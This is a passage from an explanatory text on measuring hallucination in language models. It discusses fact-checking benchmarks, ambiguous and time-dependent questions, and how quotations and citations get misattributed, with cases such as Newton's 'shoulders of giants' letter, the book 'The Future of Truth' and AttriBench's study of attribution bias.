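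Min and colleagues examined 30 statements from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, that annotators had marked as not supported, and classed five of them as subjective. One was that the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman "will surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. The system had copied this from Wikipedia, which quotes it from a journalist in *The Guardian*. The score counts the statement as a factual error, although nobody could show it to be false. The system's mistake was to present the journalist's opinion without attributing it. Min and colleagues accept that their method does not suit debatable statements.

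*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a later method, filters claim by claim. It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state in the real world, with any details of time and place needed to check them, and leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. In text written by GPT-4, it found about 2.1 checkable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories, or roughly one claim per story. A story about Melville and a talking whale contains many false sentences, but the user asked for them and the model did not present them as fact. If the model added a note saying that Melville had described the meeting in a letter, that note would be a checkable claim.

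### Disputed figures and forecasts

Published estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 run from about 8 million to more than 100 million, so there is no agreed figure against which to check a model's answer of 50 million. But if the model says "Historians agree that it was about 50 million", the published estimates show that its claim of agreement is false, even if the number is right.

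An answer of "50 million" that doesn't mention the dispute is harder to judge. Most readers would assume the figure is settled, so a strict grader could say the answer implies that historians agree. But graders would often disagree about what an answer implies, so it seems better to look for hallucinations only in what it states, and to record the unqualified figure as overconfident. Historians who disagree about the population would still all reject a figure of two billion, so a model that gave it would be hallucinating.

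It is also false to present a settled question as open. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) includes a question, taken from misleading claims on Japanese social media, about whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. Some people believe that it does, but medical references settle the matter, and a model that said doctors were divided would be inventing a controversy. "Agreed" in the second question therefore has to mean agreed among people who know the evidence, and someone has to decide who those people are. Niwa and colleagues decided in advance by accepting evidence only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. Others can see what the list contains and may object to it.

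A forecast has no reference to check it against yet. If a model predicts that solar power will dominate the US grid by 2036 and it doesn't, the forecast will have been wrong, but it was not a hallucination when the model made it. Other claims attached to a forecast may be checkable immediately, such as who made it. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss an answer saying that, according to CNN, solar power could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now". A reader can check whether CNN published this. Claimify, their claim-extraction system, nevertheless set the sentence aside, because the text did not give the current year and the grammar made it unclear whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's own.

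### Why a reference needs a date

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The claim "the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has been proved" was false in 2025 but has been true since early November 2026, when the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an AI system.

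The conjecture was already true before it was proved that November. A model that called it an established theorem in 2025 would have been right about quantum computers but wrong that the conjecture had been proved. If a model trained before the proof says in December 2026 that the conjecture "is still open", the claim is false against a current reference, although Bang and colleagues would class it as outdated and not as a hallucination. The model could truthfully say on any date that the conjecture "was open when my training data ended".

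Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a date to every label. They collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions. Three professional annotators judged each claim as of the day the researchers gathered the evidence, unless the claim named a time. By their count, the answers to 46% of the questions can change, for example when a company alters its policy or a regulator makes a decision. They also tested whether six language models were better at checking claims when the prompt gave the date. Including the date changed their scores by up to 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect was statistically significant for three of the models.

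SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used set of 4,326 short questions, leaves out questions whose answers change over time. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required question writers to make each question specific enough that its answer wouldn't change. "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" had to name a season, because later seasons could change the answer. Writers couldn't simply add "as of 2023", which the researchers thought would make the questions contrived. This keeps the labels stable, but SimpleQA therefore can't be used to test whether a model presents old information as current.

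### Questions with more than one right answer

If a user asks for the capital of Georgia and means the country, the answer "Atlanta" is unhelpful but not false, because it is correct for the US state and the question doesn't rule out that reading. The model should have asked which Georgia the user meant or given both capitals. An answer that specifies a reading is easier to judge: "the capital of the country of Georgia is Atlanta" is false. An answer that is wrong on every reading is also false, even if the question is ambiguous. For example, PGGB may stand for several things, but "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is not one of them.

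Ambiguous questions are common. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took questions that people had typed into Google and asked annotators to find every plausible answer in Wikipedia. More than half of the questions in their development and test sets had more than one plausible answer. Many of these looked clear until someone researched them. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on 4 November 2001 if the user means the London premiere, and on 16 November if the user means the general release. They set models the task of finding every plausible answer and rewriting the question to fit each one.

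In a sample of 100 questions, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear event, at 39%. For example, a question about when two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* got married could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. Unclear properties, such as whether an episode count includes a special, came next at 27%, followed by names that fit more than one person or thing at 23%.

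The Google questions come from NaturalQuestions, where DeepSeek-V3's base model matched 40.0% of the expected answers. In the version that Min and colleagues used, annotators who answered the test questions agreed with one another only 49.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute largely to ambiguity. Some of the model's answers that were marked wrong may therefore have been right on another reading of the question.

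Annotators for *AmbigQA* also found it hard to list every answer. Min and colleagues compared lists that two annotators had made independently and found an overlap of 60.8, where 100 means identical lists. Another annotator then reviewed and merged the lists. On a sample of 50 questions, the merged lists scored 89.0 against the researchers' own. People evidently agree much more on whether a proposed answer is acceptable than on the full list of acceptable answers.

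Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" conflict in this way as answers to "What is the capital of Georgia?" "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are compatible answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", because they give the same location at different scales. By this standard, 206 *AmbigQA* questions that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous are not. The distinction matters for methods that sample a model repeatedly and treat varied answers as a sign of hallucination, because a model can alternate between Tbilisi and Atlanta, or between Rome and Italy, without making a false claim.

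SimpleQA excludes ambiguous questions. Each question must have a "single, indisputable answer" and specify the kind of answer required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is not allowed because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, but asking in which city they met is allowed. A second person answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites.

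A third person then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and their answers matched the stored ones 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were mistakes by the automatic grader and 13 by the third person. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, which gives an estimated error rate of about 3%. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable websites disagree. A third question asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015.

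Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more in a later cleanup, *SimpleQA Verified*. They first reduced the set to 1,218 questions, mainly to remove duplicates and balance the topics. They then dropped 101 for ambiguity or conflicting sources and another 44 because the sources gave numbers too far apart, together about 12% of the 1,218. This doesn't show that the 3% estimate was badly wrong, because they had favored questions that leading models got wrong when choosing which to keep, and those are more likely to have faulty answers.

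They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The stored answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and a reply of 8,333 now counts as correct because it is within about 1%. Ranges are sensible for estimates, but they can allow a slightly wrong answer to be marked correct. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new rule accepts anything within about 5% of 2,111,578.

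### What hedged wording changes

Under SimpleQA's original rules, an answer that contradicts the stored one is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". Haas and colleagues kept this rule and clarified how to grade an answer that names several candidates. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the answer "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. An answer that suggests Betsy and Olivia as a possibility is incorrect. An answer that lists three pairs of names and chooses none counts as not attempted, so a model gets no credit for listing several guesses that include the right one.

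These rules measure whether an answer is right, and treat a wrong guess offered as a guess the same as a wrong answer stated as fact. That difference matters a lot to users, so Liu and colleagues want anyone who extracts claims from an answer to keep "X is true" separate from "X is likely true". Their definition of hallucination covers the second kind of claim only if it is precise enough to be falsified, and they give "X is 70% likely to be true" as an example. But one outcome can't falsify a figure of 70%, so the check has to cover many answers, like any test of calibration.

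Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had replied that Kalai's birthday is "probably 15 June". The date would still be wrong, but the answer would not be a hallucination in the sense of a false claim stated as fact. However, "probably" claims that the date is more likely right than wrong, and a model that gives a different date at each attempt has no basis for that claim. "I'm guessing, but perhaps 15 June" would have been fair. A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so adding "please verify important information" to every answer doesn't help the user judge whether the birthday is correct. Researchers who count hedged errors separately can show both how often a model is wrong and how often it warns the user.

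### Disagreement over the line itself

Neither an opinion nor a disputed claim can be a hallucination on its own, so the test's verdict doesn't depend on which of the two a value judgement is. Some philosophers would object that the test draws the line between fact and opinion in the wrong place. If value judgements can be true or false, as moral realists believe about ethics, then "*Moby-Dick* is the greatest American novel" may be false. It would then be a disputed claim instead of an opinion, because there would still be no agreed reference to show that it is false.

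Borderline wording causes more trouble in practice. One biography in the *FActScore* study listed *Zero* (2018) among an actress's successful films. Wikipedia calls the film a commercial failure, so the researchers counted the statement as contradicted. But "successful" sounds like a judgement, and a film that loses money can succeed with critics, so the verdict depends on which kind of success is meant. *FECT* (2025), which covers claims about customer service calls, describes the same difficulty. Annotators agreed when messages in the conversation implied the evidence for a claim, but disagreed when they had to make their own assumptions, for instance about whether a customer felt frustrated.

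Practice and clear guidelines reduce the disagreement. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which of 6,490 sentences contained a checkable claim. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. It reached 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident, so most of the disagreement was over sentences the annotators found difficult. There is less agreement about where one claim ends and the next begins. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports that both people and language models vary substantially in how many facts they extract from the same text.

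People also disagree when they check a claim against evidence. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their *FActScore* data to two annotators, who agreed on between 88% and 96% of the labels, depending on the system. For *VeriScore*, three annotators all agreed on 82% of 50 claims. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 of their claims, and both matched the original label 94% of the time, though their task was easier because they were given the passage on which that label was based.

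The larger uncertainty comes from claims that the evidence doesn't settle. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Some claims were too general to verify, such as one that the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* had published an unidentified systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine in 2019. *VeriScore* counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so it would classify 45% of these claims as unsupported, although the search results contradicted fewer than 3%. The true share of false claims probably lies between these figures, since a search can miss evidence against a claim.

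Leaving claims out of a test also changes its results. Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims, and annotators found 250 of them false. Another 9.1% were set aside as opinions or other statements that can't be true or false, a label that required all three annotators to agree. For 29.2%, the annotators found too little evidence to decide. The false claims are 13% of the total but 21% of those the annotators could judge true or false.

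## Quotations and citations credited to the wrong origin

An *attribution* is a claim that certain words, an idea or a finding come from a named person or work. If a model says that *Moby-Dick* is the greatest American novel and that Albert Einstein said so, the judgment of the novel is an opinion, but a reader can check whether Einstein said it. Attributions take more work to judge than simple facts such as birthdays, because most of them contain several claims, and some of those can be true while others are false.

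### The claims inside an attribution

Suppose a model answers that Isaac Newton coined the phrase "standing on the shoulders of giants" in a letter to the scientist Robert Hooke. The answer makes four claims:

- The words are genuine, meaning that somebody wrote or said them before the model did.
- Newton wrote or said them.
- They appear in his letter to Hooke.
- Nobody used the phrase before him.

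Newton did write the phrase in that letter, but other people had used the image for more than 500 years, so he didn't coin it.

An attribution is entirely false if the quoted words are invented, because nobody said them. If the words are genuine, it may be partly true. The person may have written them in a different book, in which case only the book is wrong, or used them long after someone else, in which case only the claim that they came first is wrong.

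An attribution is false only if the relationship it states doesn't hold. Newton used the phrase but didn't coin it. A grader who rejects every answer that names Newton, because the phrase is older, will wrongly reject answers that say only that he used it.

A person can be related to a sentence in many ways, such as coining it, quoting it, translating it, making it famous or writing it for a character in a novel. Each of these supports a true attribution if the answer gives the right relation. The question "Who said it?" doesn't specify the relation, so it can have several right answers that are compatible, just as "Rome" and "Italy" are both right answers for the location of the Colosseum.

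An answer that paraphrases someone only has to give their meaning correctly, but one that puts a statement in quotation marks must also give their words, or a fair translation of them.

### "Standing on the shoulders of giants"

The image is medieval. In 1123 the French philosopher William of Conches wrote, in his notes on the Latin grammarian Priscian, that the people of his own time were like a dwarf on a giant's shoulders. He said they saw further because they had all the books of the ancients as well as their own, not because they were greater. In 1159 John of Salisbury wrote that Bernard of Chartres, who had taught at the cathedral school there, "used to compare us to dwarfs perched on the shoulders of giants".

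The evidence for Bernard of Chartres is therefore a report that John of Salisbury wrote decades later. It is enough to say that, according to John, Bernard made the comparison, but not that Bernard coined it, because William's notes are older than John's report and William credits nobody in the passage. William may have learned the comparison from Bernard, or both may have repeated something older.

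John wrote in Latin, and the English words above come from Daniel McGarry's 1955 translation. An answer can still fairly quote them and credit Bernard, since readers know that a medieval teacher didn't speak modern English. McGarry is the right answer only if the question is who wrote the English version.

Quoting a sentence doesn't mean agreeing with it. In a 1531 book, the Spanish scholar Juan Luis Vives included the comparison of modern scholars to dwarfs on the shoulders of giants in order to reject it, arguing that ancients and moderns were all the same height. Attributing that view to him is therefore wrong, even though the comparison appears in his book.

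Newton's version comes from a letter early in his correspondence with Hooke, which the Historical Society of Pennsylvania catalogs as *Isaac Newton letter to Robert Hooke, 1675*. In it, Newton accepts an invitation to correspond privately, asks Hooke to criticize his papers, and writes, "If I have seen further it is by standing on the shoulders of giants." Some writers read this as a jibe at Hooke, who had a curved spine. Nobody has settled what Newton intended, but that dispute doesn't affect who wrote the words.

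A model can correctly date the letter to either 1675 or 1676. In England at that time the new year began on 25 March, so 5 February fell in 1675 by the calendar Newton used and in 1676 by the modern one. Linda Hall Library's *Isaac Newton* (2026) gives the date as 5 February 1675/76.

Newton's version of the phrase is now the best known, but his letter can account for the phrase's popularity only after it first appeared in print in 1855. By then English readers could find the image in Robert Burton's *The Anatomy of Melancholy* (in the edition of 1624), in a collection of proverbs by George Herbert (1651) and in an essay by Samuel Taylor Coleridge (1828).

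| Attribution | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Newton used the phrase in a letter to Hooke" | true |
| "Newton coined the phrase" | false |
| "John of Salisbury credits Bernard of Chartres with the comparison" | true |
| "Bernard of Chartres was the first to make the comparison" | possible, but unproven |
| "Bernard of Chartres wrote the book that reports the comparison" | false, because John wrote it |

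People made convincing false citations of this saying long before language models existed. Burton credited it to "Didacus Stella", the Spanish theologian Diego de Estella, and gave the place as "in luc 10, tom. ii", meaning chapter 10 in the second volume of Estella's commentary on the Gospel of Luke. Later editors took "luc" for the Roman poet Lucan and cited book 2, line 10 of his *Pharsalia*, which does not contain the saying. The saying was genuine, but the author and work were wrong, and the exact line number made the citation look researched.

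### Einstein and the definition of insanity

Quote Investigator (2017), a website that traces sayings to their earliest known appearances, found no substantive evidence that Einstein ever defined insanity as repeating an action and hoping for a new outcome, though many people believe he did. *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein*, a reference book edited by Alice Calaprice, lists the line as a misattribution.

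The saying "Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results" has been credited to Einstein, who died in 1955. The earliest close match that Quote Investigator gives is from October 1981, when a newspaper in Knoxville, Tennessee, reported that a woman had said it at a meeting of Al-Anon, an organization for the families of alcoholics. A month later, Narcotics Anonymous printed a similar sentence in a pamphlet. Einstein's name was attached to the saying by 1990, when a Texas newspaper quoted a district attorney who credited him with it.

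The first known record of the saying dates from 26 years after Einstein's death, and the first known mention of him in connection with it came another nine years later. Nobody can prove that he never said it in private, but a model that states as fact that he did is making a false claim by the standard of the best available references. The most accurate answer is that there's no evidence he said it, and that it probably began in one of the twelve-step groups. A model that credits Einstein may well be repeating a mistake from its training corpus, but that doesn't make the attribution true.

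Some attributions of the same sentence are correct. Rita Mae Brown used it in her novel *Sudden Death* (1983), where the narrator recalls it as a remark by a character called Jane Fulton. An answer can correctly state that Brown wrote it in the novel or that Fulton says it there. "The sportswriter Jane Fulton said it in 1983" is false if the answer doesn't mention the novel, because no such sportswriter existed. "Rita Mae Brown coined it" is also false, because the Knoxville article is two years older.

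An attribution can also credit someone with an idea rather than a sentence. In 1955 the psychologist George A. Kelly defined a disorder as a personal construction that someone keeps using "in spite of consistent invalidation". It would be reasonable to say that Kelly expressed a similar idea before the Al-Anon meeting, but quoting the popular sentence as his would be a misattribution.

Claims about who said something first are the least secure, because they depend on how far anyone has searched. Until July 2019, the earliest appearance that Quote Investigator knew of was the pamphlet from November 1981. Then Mullins (2019), in *Insanity is doing the same thing over and over, expecting different results*, told a mailing list on American English about the Knoxville article, and the website added it the next day. An answer that called the pamphlet the earliest known source went out of date that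 week, so "the earliest known source" needs a date. "The first person to say it" is a stronger claim, because no search can fully rule out an earlier source.

### Invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*

An invented quotation has no original source to find. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, a media entrepreneur, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. It credits the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage that begins, "The most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror". Swisher told *The New York Times* that she "never said that".

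The Miami Herald also ran the newspaper's report, under the title *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Reporters found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book they reviewed. Rosenbaum accepted responsibility and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as he had disclosed in the acknowledgments.

Rosenbaum (2026) later raised his count to 26 quotations that failed checking, in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, an essay that *Fortune* published in October. Harbinger (2026) puts the number of quotations fabricated by AI at about 20 in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview from November. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes genuine quotations with the wrong source.

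The book did contain at least one of those. The replies that the *Times* received make it possible to sort five quotations by the claim that failed:

| Person quoted | Genuine words? | Said by this person? | In the work named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher | no | no | – |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett (two quotations) | apparently not | no | no |
| Meredith Broussard | yes | yes | no |
| Lee McIntyre | only the first part | only the first part | – |

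(A dash means that the newspaper's report mentions no particular work.)

Rosenbaum attributed two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett said that they aren't in the book "and they are also wrong". One describes how people combine "emotional and social signals", but in her view there are no such signals, only signals to which the brain gives an emotional or social meaning.

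The case of Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, is nearly the opposite. The book quotes him as describing "a form of ideological supremacy" that uses falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". He confirmed the first phrase but said the second wasn't his wording. He also said the ideas agreed with his work, and that someone could describe his work this way without quotation marks.

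Rosenbaum quoted Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and cited her book *Artificial Unintelligence* as the source. Broussard did say those words, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book.

These errors call for different corrections. A new source note would be enough for Broussard. McIntyre's second phrase could stay as a paraphrase. The passages credited to Swisher and Barrett have to be removed, because no change of source or punctuation would make them true. Five quotations out of 26 are too few to show which kind of error was most common, especially since reporters presumably asked about the ones that looked most doubtful.

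Rosenbaum says the errors survived five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes, and Harbinger says some 30 people worked on the book. Rosenbaum writes that the AI tools' early mistakes were easy to catch because they came with dead web links, false identification numbers for papers, or no source at all. The errors that got through read smoothly. Editing of this kind removes the clumsiest inventions first, so those that reach print are likely to be the most convincing.

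Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was using it to edit. This is plausible because a language model that rewrites a paragraph generates the tokens inside quotation marks the same way as those outside them, so it can change a quotation and leave the speaker's name in place. That could explain why McIntyre's quotation is half genuine. But this account is Rosenbaum's own reconstruction, and an AI tool could also have supplied both a false quotation and a name when he was doing research.

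In the *Fortune* essay, Rosenbaum also printed ChatGPT's reply to a request to explain OpenAI's position on truth, with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT presumably did produce those words, but a chatbot's answer about its developer is not a statement by the developer, so the reply is not evidence of OpenAI's position.

Harbinger reports Rosenbaum's advice to open every link that an AI tool supplies and confirm that the exact words appear on the page. Doing so would have exposed the passage credited to Swisher, because no such page could exist, and shown that Broussard's words were not in her book. The check works less well for the definition of insanity, because many web pages credit that sentence to Einstein. For an old saying, a reader needs a dated source from the speaker's lifetime, or the findings of someone who has looked for one.

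### How often models name the right author

To measure how often models credit the wrong person, researchers need many quotations whose authors they already know. Berman, Chang and colleagues built such a test, AttriBench, to find out whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others (*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, April 2026).

The researchers drew quotations of 5 to 30 words from an existing collection of 500,000 and made two sets. One has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. The researchers matched the groups for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each author's name.

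The researchers then gave eleven models each quotation with the request "Please identify the author of the following quote." The models had to answer in one sentence without a web search, and the researchers averaged the results over three attempts. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author for about 25–27% of the first set and 21–23% of the second. At least six of the eleven scored under 10% on both sets, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B, scored under 2%.

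Low accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model made a false attribution, because the model could have said that it didn't know. Berman and colleagues also report how often the models named nobody. On the first set, GPT-5.1 named nobody for about 13% of the quotations, averaged over the four groups. It was right on 26.7%, so it must have named the wrong person for about 60%. When it gave a name, the name was wrong about seven times in ten.

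GPT-OSS-120B abstained about twice as often, but still named the wrong person for nearly three-quarters of the quotations. The paper counts a missing name as a failure because the prompt asked for one, but for someone who wants to avoid hallucinations, "I don't know" is much better than a wrong name.

All the models did better with famous authors, and the link between fame and accuracy was strongest for the best models. A count of Google results is a rough measure of fame, so the researchers also counted how often each name appears in Dolma, an open corpus made for training language models. The two counts had a correlation of 0.85 for the first set of authors and 0.77 for the second, so the famous authors in this test were roughly those who appear often in training text.

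The paper suggests two reasons for the effect of fame. A model has probably seen more text by and about famous authors, so it has had more chances to learn what they said. A model that doesn't recognize a quotation may also guess from its style or subject, and it is more likely to guess a well-known name. Such guesses would be right more often for famous authors, but would also credit them with the words of obscure ones. The accuracy figures alone can't separate these explanations, but counting which wrong names the models gave would help.

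Most of the quotations are obscure, whoever wrote them. The researchers searched Google for the full text of 3,188 of them together with the author's name, and the median quotation had only about 30 to 36 results, depending on the group. A well-read person without a search engine would presumably do badly on this test too. The test is of little use for judging performance on well-known sayings, where the danger is that the popular answer is wrong.

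Matching the authors for fame did not remove the differences between groups. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet answered correctly about ten percentage points more often for White men than for any other group in the first set. Nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate on White authors as on Latino or Asian authors. The search for quotations alongside their authors' names found similar numbers for Black and White men and women. The cause of the gaps in the first set remains unclear, since they don't seem to come from how often each exact quotation appears online beside its author's name.

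AttriBench accepts only one author for each quotation, so the researchers dropped any quotation that the original collection listed under several people. This avoids marking a model wrong for answering "Bernard of Chartres" when the collection also lists Newton, but it removes many sayings with more than one legitimate attribution. Some will remain. If the collection listed the definition of insanity only under Rita Mae Brown, a model that correctly traced it to an Al-Anon meeting would get no credit. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a manual check of 200 quotations found two wrong authors.

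The test conditions probably lowered the scores as well. The researchers switched off reasoning in every model that allowed it and used the lowest reasoning setting for GPT-OSS-120B, so the models couldn't write out candidates and compare them before answering. The 21 to 27% scores show what good models from around the start of 2026 could recall immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, and a current chatbot that reasons and searches the web would probably do much better, at least with quotations that appear online next to the right name.

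### When models leave the author out

A model can also fail to mention where a quotation comes from. Berman and colleagues tested this with a second prompt, which asked the models to "briefly summarize the context" in which the quotation was written. The prompt didn't ask for the author, but most people would expect such a summary to name them.

The models often left out the quoted author's name. GPT-5.1 did so for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women, and Kimi-K2.5 for 26% and 40%. In one example, GPT-5.1 identified two similarly famous authors when the researchers asked who they were, but when it summarized the context, it named one and left out the novelist Alice Walker.

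Which model scored higher also depended on the prompt. On the first set, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of quotations when asked directly, and Kimi-K2.5 did so for 22.5%. When the models were asked for the context, GPT-5.1 fell to 13.0% and Kimi-K2.5 to 16.4%. A test that uses one kind of question can therefore give a poor idea of how a model credits people in ordinary use.

Berman and colleagues call these omissions *suppression*. They accept that it isn't always clear whether an author should be named, and are mainly concerned that models name authors from some groups less often than others. An omission is not a hallucination, because an answer that credits nobody contains no false attribution. But it can still deprive an author of credit, and it leaves the reader with no attribution to check.

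Ignorance can't explain all the omissions. In another version of the test, the prompt listed five quotations with their authors' names, including the quotation being tested. The models were almost always right when asked directly who the author was. When asked only for the quotation's context, GPT-5.1 still failed to give the correct author for about 4% of a sample from the first set. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on about 17% of the full set, and Llama-4 Maverick on about 21%.

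These failures include answers with no name as well as answers with the wrong one, so the rate of false attributions can be no higher than these figures and is probably much lower. When the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the prompt, all the models became nearly perfect. Most failures therefore seem to have occurred because the models didn't treat the name as part of the task, not because they confused one author with another.

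### Made-up quotations, references and news sources

Every quotation in AttriBench is supposed to be genuine, so the test can't show how often models make quotations up. In *QUILL*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead asked models to fill a gap in a passage with a famous quotation that suited the context. They found that the models of the time often invented quotations or credited genuine ones to the wrong person.

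They scored these two faults separately. *Authenticity* is 1 if a quotation comes from a well-known person or work and 0 if not. *Credibility* is 1 if the quotation matches the author or source that the passage mentions. If the passage introduces a line by Newton and the model supplies a genuine line by Coleridge, the answer scores 1 for authenticity but 0 for credibility. An invented line scores 0 for authenticity, however well it suits the passage.

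Xiao and colleagues checked each quotation against a database they had built of 32,022 English and Chinese quotations. If it wasn't there, they used search engines and had GPT-4o extract the author and source from the results. When the engines disagreed, the researchers compared the answers by hand. This is a reasonable way to find invented quotations, because at least one search engine would probably find a real quotation that was famous.

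The database is a weaker way to find misattributions than Quote Investigator's method of looking for a quotation's earliest dated appearance. Its English part came from BrainyQuote, AZ Quotes and Goodreads, websites that collect quotations. Annotators checked 100 entries from each of the database's three parts and accepted 97 to 99 per part, but they relied on search engines, so a false attribution repeated on thousands of pages could pass. Quote Investigator's method takes far longer, but repetition doesn't cause the same errors.

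A reference to a scholarly paper has even more parts that can be wrong, including the authors, title, journal, year and page numbers. ChatGPT got two of them wrong for Adam Kalai's dissertation. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, such as a wrong date or volume number.

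Jake Linardon and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (2025). The model wrote six literature reviews, and 35 of its 176 references, or 20%, were to papers that don't exist. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This resembles the effect of fame in AttriBench, though three topics are too few to establish a pattern.

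The two studies used different topics and instructions, so their similar rates, 20% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-4, don't show whether newer models had improved. Both studies also tested models that had to write references without relying on a search. Letting a model look papers up can reduce invented references, but the model can still cite a real paper for a finding that isn't in it. Catching this error requires reading the paper, not just checking that it exists.

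*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes how 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested assistants that do search. Journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

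The 31% counts missing sources together with incorrect and misleading ones, so it is not a rate of false attributions. Crediting the BBC with something it never reported is a hallucination, while giving no source for a correct statement only makes the statement harder to check. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against less than 25% for each of the other assistants. All four answered questions about the same events in the same weeks of May and June 2025, so a gap that large must come mostly from how each product finds and presents its sources.

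## Telling a repeated falsehood from an invented one

A model that credits Einstein with the definition of insanity makes a mistake that many web pages also make. A model that credits Kara Swisher with words nobody ever said has probably made the words up. Both attributions are hallucinations and they read equally well, so the answers don't show which of them came from the training corpus. Any claim that a reference can settle is either true or false, and either present in the corpus or absent from it. That gives four combinations:

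| | Present in the training corpus | Absent from the training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Recall | Sound inference or lucky guess |
| **False** | Imitated falsehood | Fabrication |

A model that gives Einstein's birthday is recalling it, since a great many texts state the date. A model that works out that 1241 × 123 is 152,643 makes a sound inference if no text in its corpus contains the answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered "14812" to the same question, which is presumably a fabrication. If no text gives Adam Kalai's birthday, a model that states the right date has made a lucky guess.

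A claim is present in the training corpus if any text there makes it, in any wording. Finding a false claim there doesn't prove that the model imitated it, because a model could guess a wrong date that some page happens to give.

### When the definitions agree

If every statement in the training corpus is true, the model has no falsehoods to repeat, so any false claim it makes is invented. Kalai and colleagues compare answers with the facts, while Bang and colleagues compare them with the corpus, but in this case both would count every false claim as a hallucination.

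They can still disagree about true claims, such as lucky guesses. Once the corpus contains errors, they also disagree about some false ones:

| Claim | Hallucination, compared with the facts? | Hallucination, compared with the corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | no | no |
| Sound inference | no | no, if the corpus supports the conclusion |
| Lucky guess | no | yes |
| Imitated falsehood | yes | no |
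| Fabrication | yes | yes |

Statements in a corpus can also become false as the world changes, as with the outdated answer about the Tokyo Olympics. The two definitions therefore agree about every false claim only if everything in the corpus is still true when someone judges the answer.

### Popular misconceptions

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which they define as false answers that have a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. A false claim from one obscure page would therefore not usually qualify. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and superstition. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

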